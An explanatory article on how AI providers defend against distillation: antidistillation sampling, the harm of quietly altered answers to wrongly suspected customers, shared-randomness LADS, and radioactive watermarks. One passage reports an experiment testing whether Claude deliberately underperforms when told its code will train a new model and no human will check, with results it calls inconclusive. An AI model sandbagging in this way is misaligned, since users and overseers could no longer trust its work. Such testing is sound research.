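A provider can also alter its answers to a suspected copier so that they spoil the copy's training. Prediction poisoning did this for image classifiers and translation models. Antidistillation sampling (Savani and colleagues, 2025) does it for language models by changing how the original model, called the teacher, chooses each token. The method favours tokens that increase the error of the copy, called the student, on particular tasks, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues,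 2026).

In simplified form, a rule of this kind gives each possible next token *v* the probability

q(v) = p(v) · e^(λ·d(v)) / Z

Here *p(v)* is the teacher's normal probability for token *v*, and *d(v)* estimates how much the student's error would rise if it trained on that token. The provider sets λ to control the strength of the change, and when λ is zero, the model answers normally. Z is the sum of the adjusted values for all tokens, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

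Like prediction poisoning, the estimate *d(v)* depends on the direction in which training would move the student's weights. If *s(v)* is the student's probability for the token and *E* its error on, say, a set of mathematics problems, then for a small training step

d(v) ≈ ∇E · ∇ln s(v)

apart from a constant for the size of the step. A positive value means that the step makes the student worse at mathematics. The provider again has to calculate the gradients on a stand-in, and the method will work less well if the real student responds differently.

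In a made-up example, the teacher has written "18 pens at three for $2 make" and is about to give the number of groups. Either "six" or "6" would be a correct token, and "nine" would be a mistake.

| Next token | d(v) | Normal probability | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six | 0 | 60% | 46% | 31% |
| 6 | 1 | 35% | 44% | 50% |
| nine | 2 | 5% | 10% | 19% |

Much of the change is harmless, such as writing "6" instead of "six", but the chance of a wrong number almost quadruples at the stronger setting. The provider can choose a smaller λ to protect customers better, though this hinders the copier less. Diao and colleagues likewise object that defenses that alter answers, from prediction poisoning to antidistillation sampling, can lower the quality of the answers honest users receive.

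### When the suspect is an honest customer

The US agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected copiers. This spares most customers, but it is more harmful to those wrongly suspected than blocking their requests would be. A blocked customer gets an error message and can complain, while one who receives a quietly altered answer may put a faulty calculation into a report or a bug into a program without learning that the service caused it.

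Copiers may be better placed than customers to notice when a provider quietly alters its answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies use sophisticated quality checks to look for defensive countermeasures. A small business that asks Claude to write a spreadsheet formula probably has no such checks, so quiet alteration could do the most damage to people the provider never meant to target.

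Anthropic has announced a related kind of hidden intervention. In June 2026, Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted the company's description of safeguards against using Claude Fable 5 to develop competing models. Users are not told when these safeguards reduce the model's effectiveness, for example by modifying the prompt. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and said that its interventions against distillation would be visible to users. Willison believed the company had not announced silent interventions before.

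Customers who know that a provider may secretly weaken answers have reason to wonder whether each poor result was deliberate. unwire.hk's *Claude Code 獲告知程式碼用於訓練新模型 會故意搞破壞？* (2026) reports that some users suspected Claude of deliberately doing bad work on AI research. The researcher Xinya Du tested this by giving Claude Opus 5.5 the same programming tasks with different instructions. In some versions, Du told Claude that the code would be used to train a new model, and in some of those, also that no human would check it.

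In a first round of tasks on speeding up code for graphics chips, the success rate was 92% without the extra information and 69% with both statements. Average time rose from 608 to 865 seconds. In a larger repeat, the gap in success rates narrowed, and it was no longer clear that there was any drop. Claude also fixed the planted error in all 81 attempts at a separate debugging task.

Du's results don't confirm sabotage, and the experiment didn't involve distilling a model. But a customer who gets one bad answer has far less evidence than Du had after dozens of trials, and could hardly tell a hidden defence from an ordinary mistake.

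### Sharing random numbers between accounts

Diao and colleagues propose Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling (LADS), which applies to every account, so the service does not have to decide who is a copier. LADS relies on the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words. With the same prompt and the same random numbers, the model gives the same answer.

In the simplest version, the provider uses one secret list of random numbers for all accounts. Each account's first request uses the first entry, its second request uses the second, and so on. A customer who repeats a prompt still gets varied answers. But if 100 accounts send the same prompt as their first request, they all receive the same answer, so a copier who controls them pays for 100 answers and gets only one distinct answer.

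Diao and colleagues use "lossless" to mean that, for any single account, each answer has exactly the same chance of appearing as it would without the defence, and answers to successive requests remain independent of each other. Unlike the rule in the pens example, LADS therefore doesn't make a wrong number more likely.

They also prove a limit on how well the copy learns. A model usually makes more errors on new examples than on its training data, and the difference between the two is called the generalisation gap. For a copier with *K* accounts that each send *T* requests, the bound on this gap shrinks as follows:

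- With ordinary sampling, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√(K·T).
- With the simple version of LADS, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

If the copier sends 1,000 requests from each of 100 accounts, it gets 100,000 answers. Under LADS only 1,000 of them are distinct, so the bound is ten times as large as it would be if all were distinct. Adding more accounts doesn't help, and although the copier could send more requests from each account, a provider can more easily notice heavy use of one account.

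That result assumes that everyone asks for the same thing. In the full version, the random numbers depend on the meaning of the query and on how many similar queries the account has already sent. Copiers who send related queries from different accounts therefore get related answers, which contain less new information than independent ones. How much information they lose depends on how many kinds of query their task involves, so the tenfold figure does not apply directly to a campaign that covers many subjects.

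Diao and colleagues tested LADS on image generators, with requests spread over 50 accounts, and on language models. In the language tests, the teacher was a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the students were three much smaller models trained in mathematics and programming. In both the image and the language tests, students did worse when the teacher used LADS.

The term "lossless" applies only to one customer with one account. If thirty pupils each ask for a story idea, and it is each pupil's first request of that kind, they could all receive the same one. Colleagues who compare answers from separate accounts would also catch fewer mistakes, because the model could repeat the same mistake to all of them. These harms are smaller than a secretly altered calculation, but honest users would bear them too.

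### Marks that survive training

A provider that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it happened. Krishna and colleagues' watermark for language classifiers relied on deliberate wrong answers. In 2022, He and colleagues proposed watermarking the output of text-generation services through word choice.

In one common kind of text watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves, and the division changes with the preceding word. The service slightly favours words from one half. Readers see normal sentences, but someone with the key can count the favoured words, which should make up about 50% of text from another source.

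A watermark is useful against copying only if it passes from the teacher's text into the student's. Sander and colleagues found in 2024 that it can, and called such watermarks "radioactive". According to Diao and colleagues, the study showed that a statistical test can find traces of the mark in a student trained on watermarked text, even when only a small part of the training data was watermarked.

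A large sample makes a faint trace detectable. If a copy uses favoured words 51% of the time instead of the 50% expected by chance, 1,000 words would contain about 510 of them instead of 500, a difference that chance easily produces. In 100,000 words, the excess would be about 1,000, more than six times the typical chance variation of 158. A model that isn't a copy would show such an excess less than once in a billion tests. Anyone can download the weights of several models from the accused Chinese companies, so collecting enough text from them would be easy.

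Other researchers have varied the method. GINSEW (2023) adds a secret wave-shaped signal to the sampling process, and Antidistillation Fingerprinting (2026) adds a penalty that leaves a recognisable fingerprint. Diao and colleagues point out that watermarks don't stop anyone from training a copy and that most change the model's answers for every user, though usually much less than a defence designed to spoil training does.

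A watermark could provide some of the evidence missing from the disputes of 2026, but it would not show who had collected the text. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, used conversations that other users had posted online. If such conversations were watermarked, a model trained on them could acquire the watermark even if its developer had never queried the original model.
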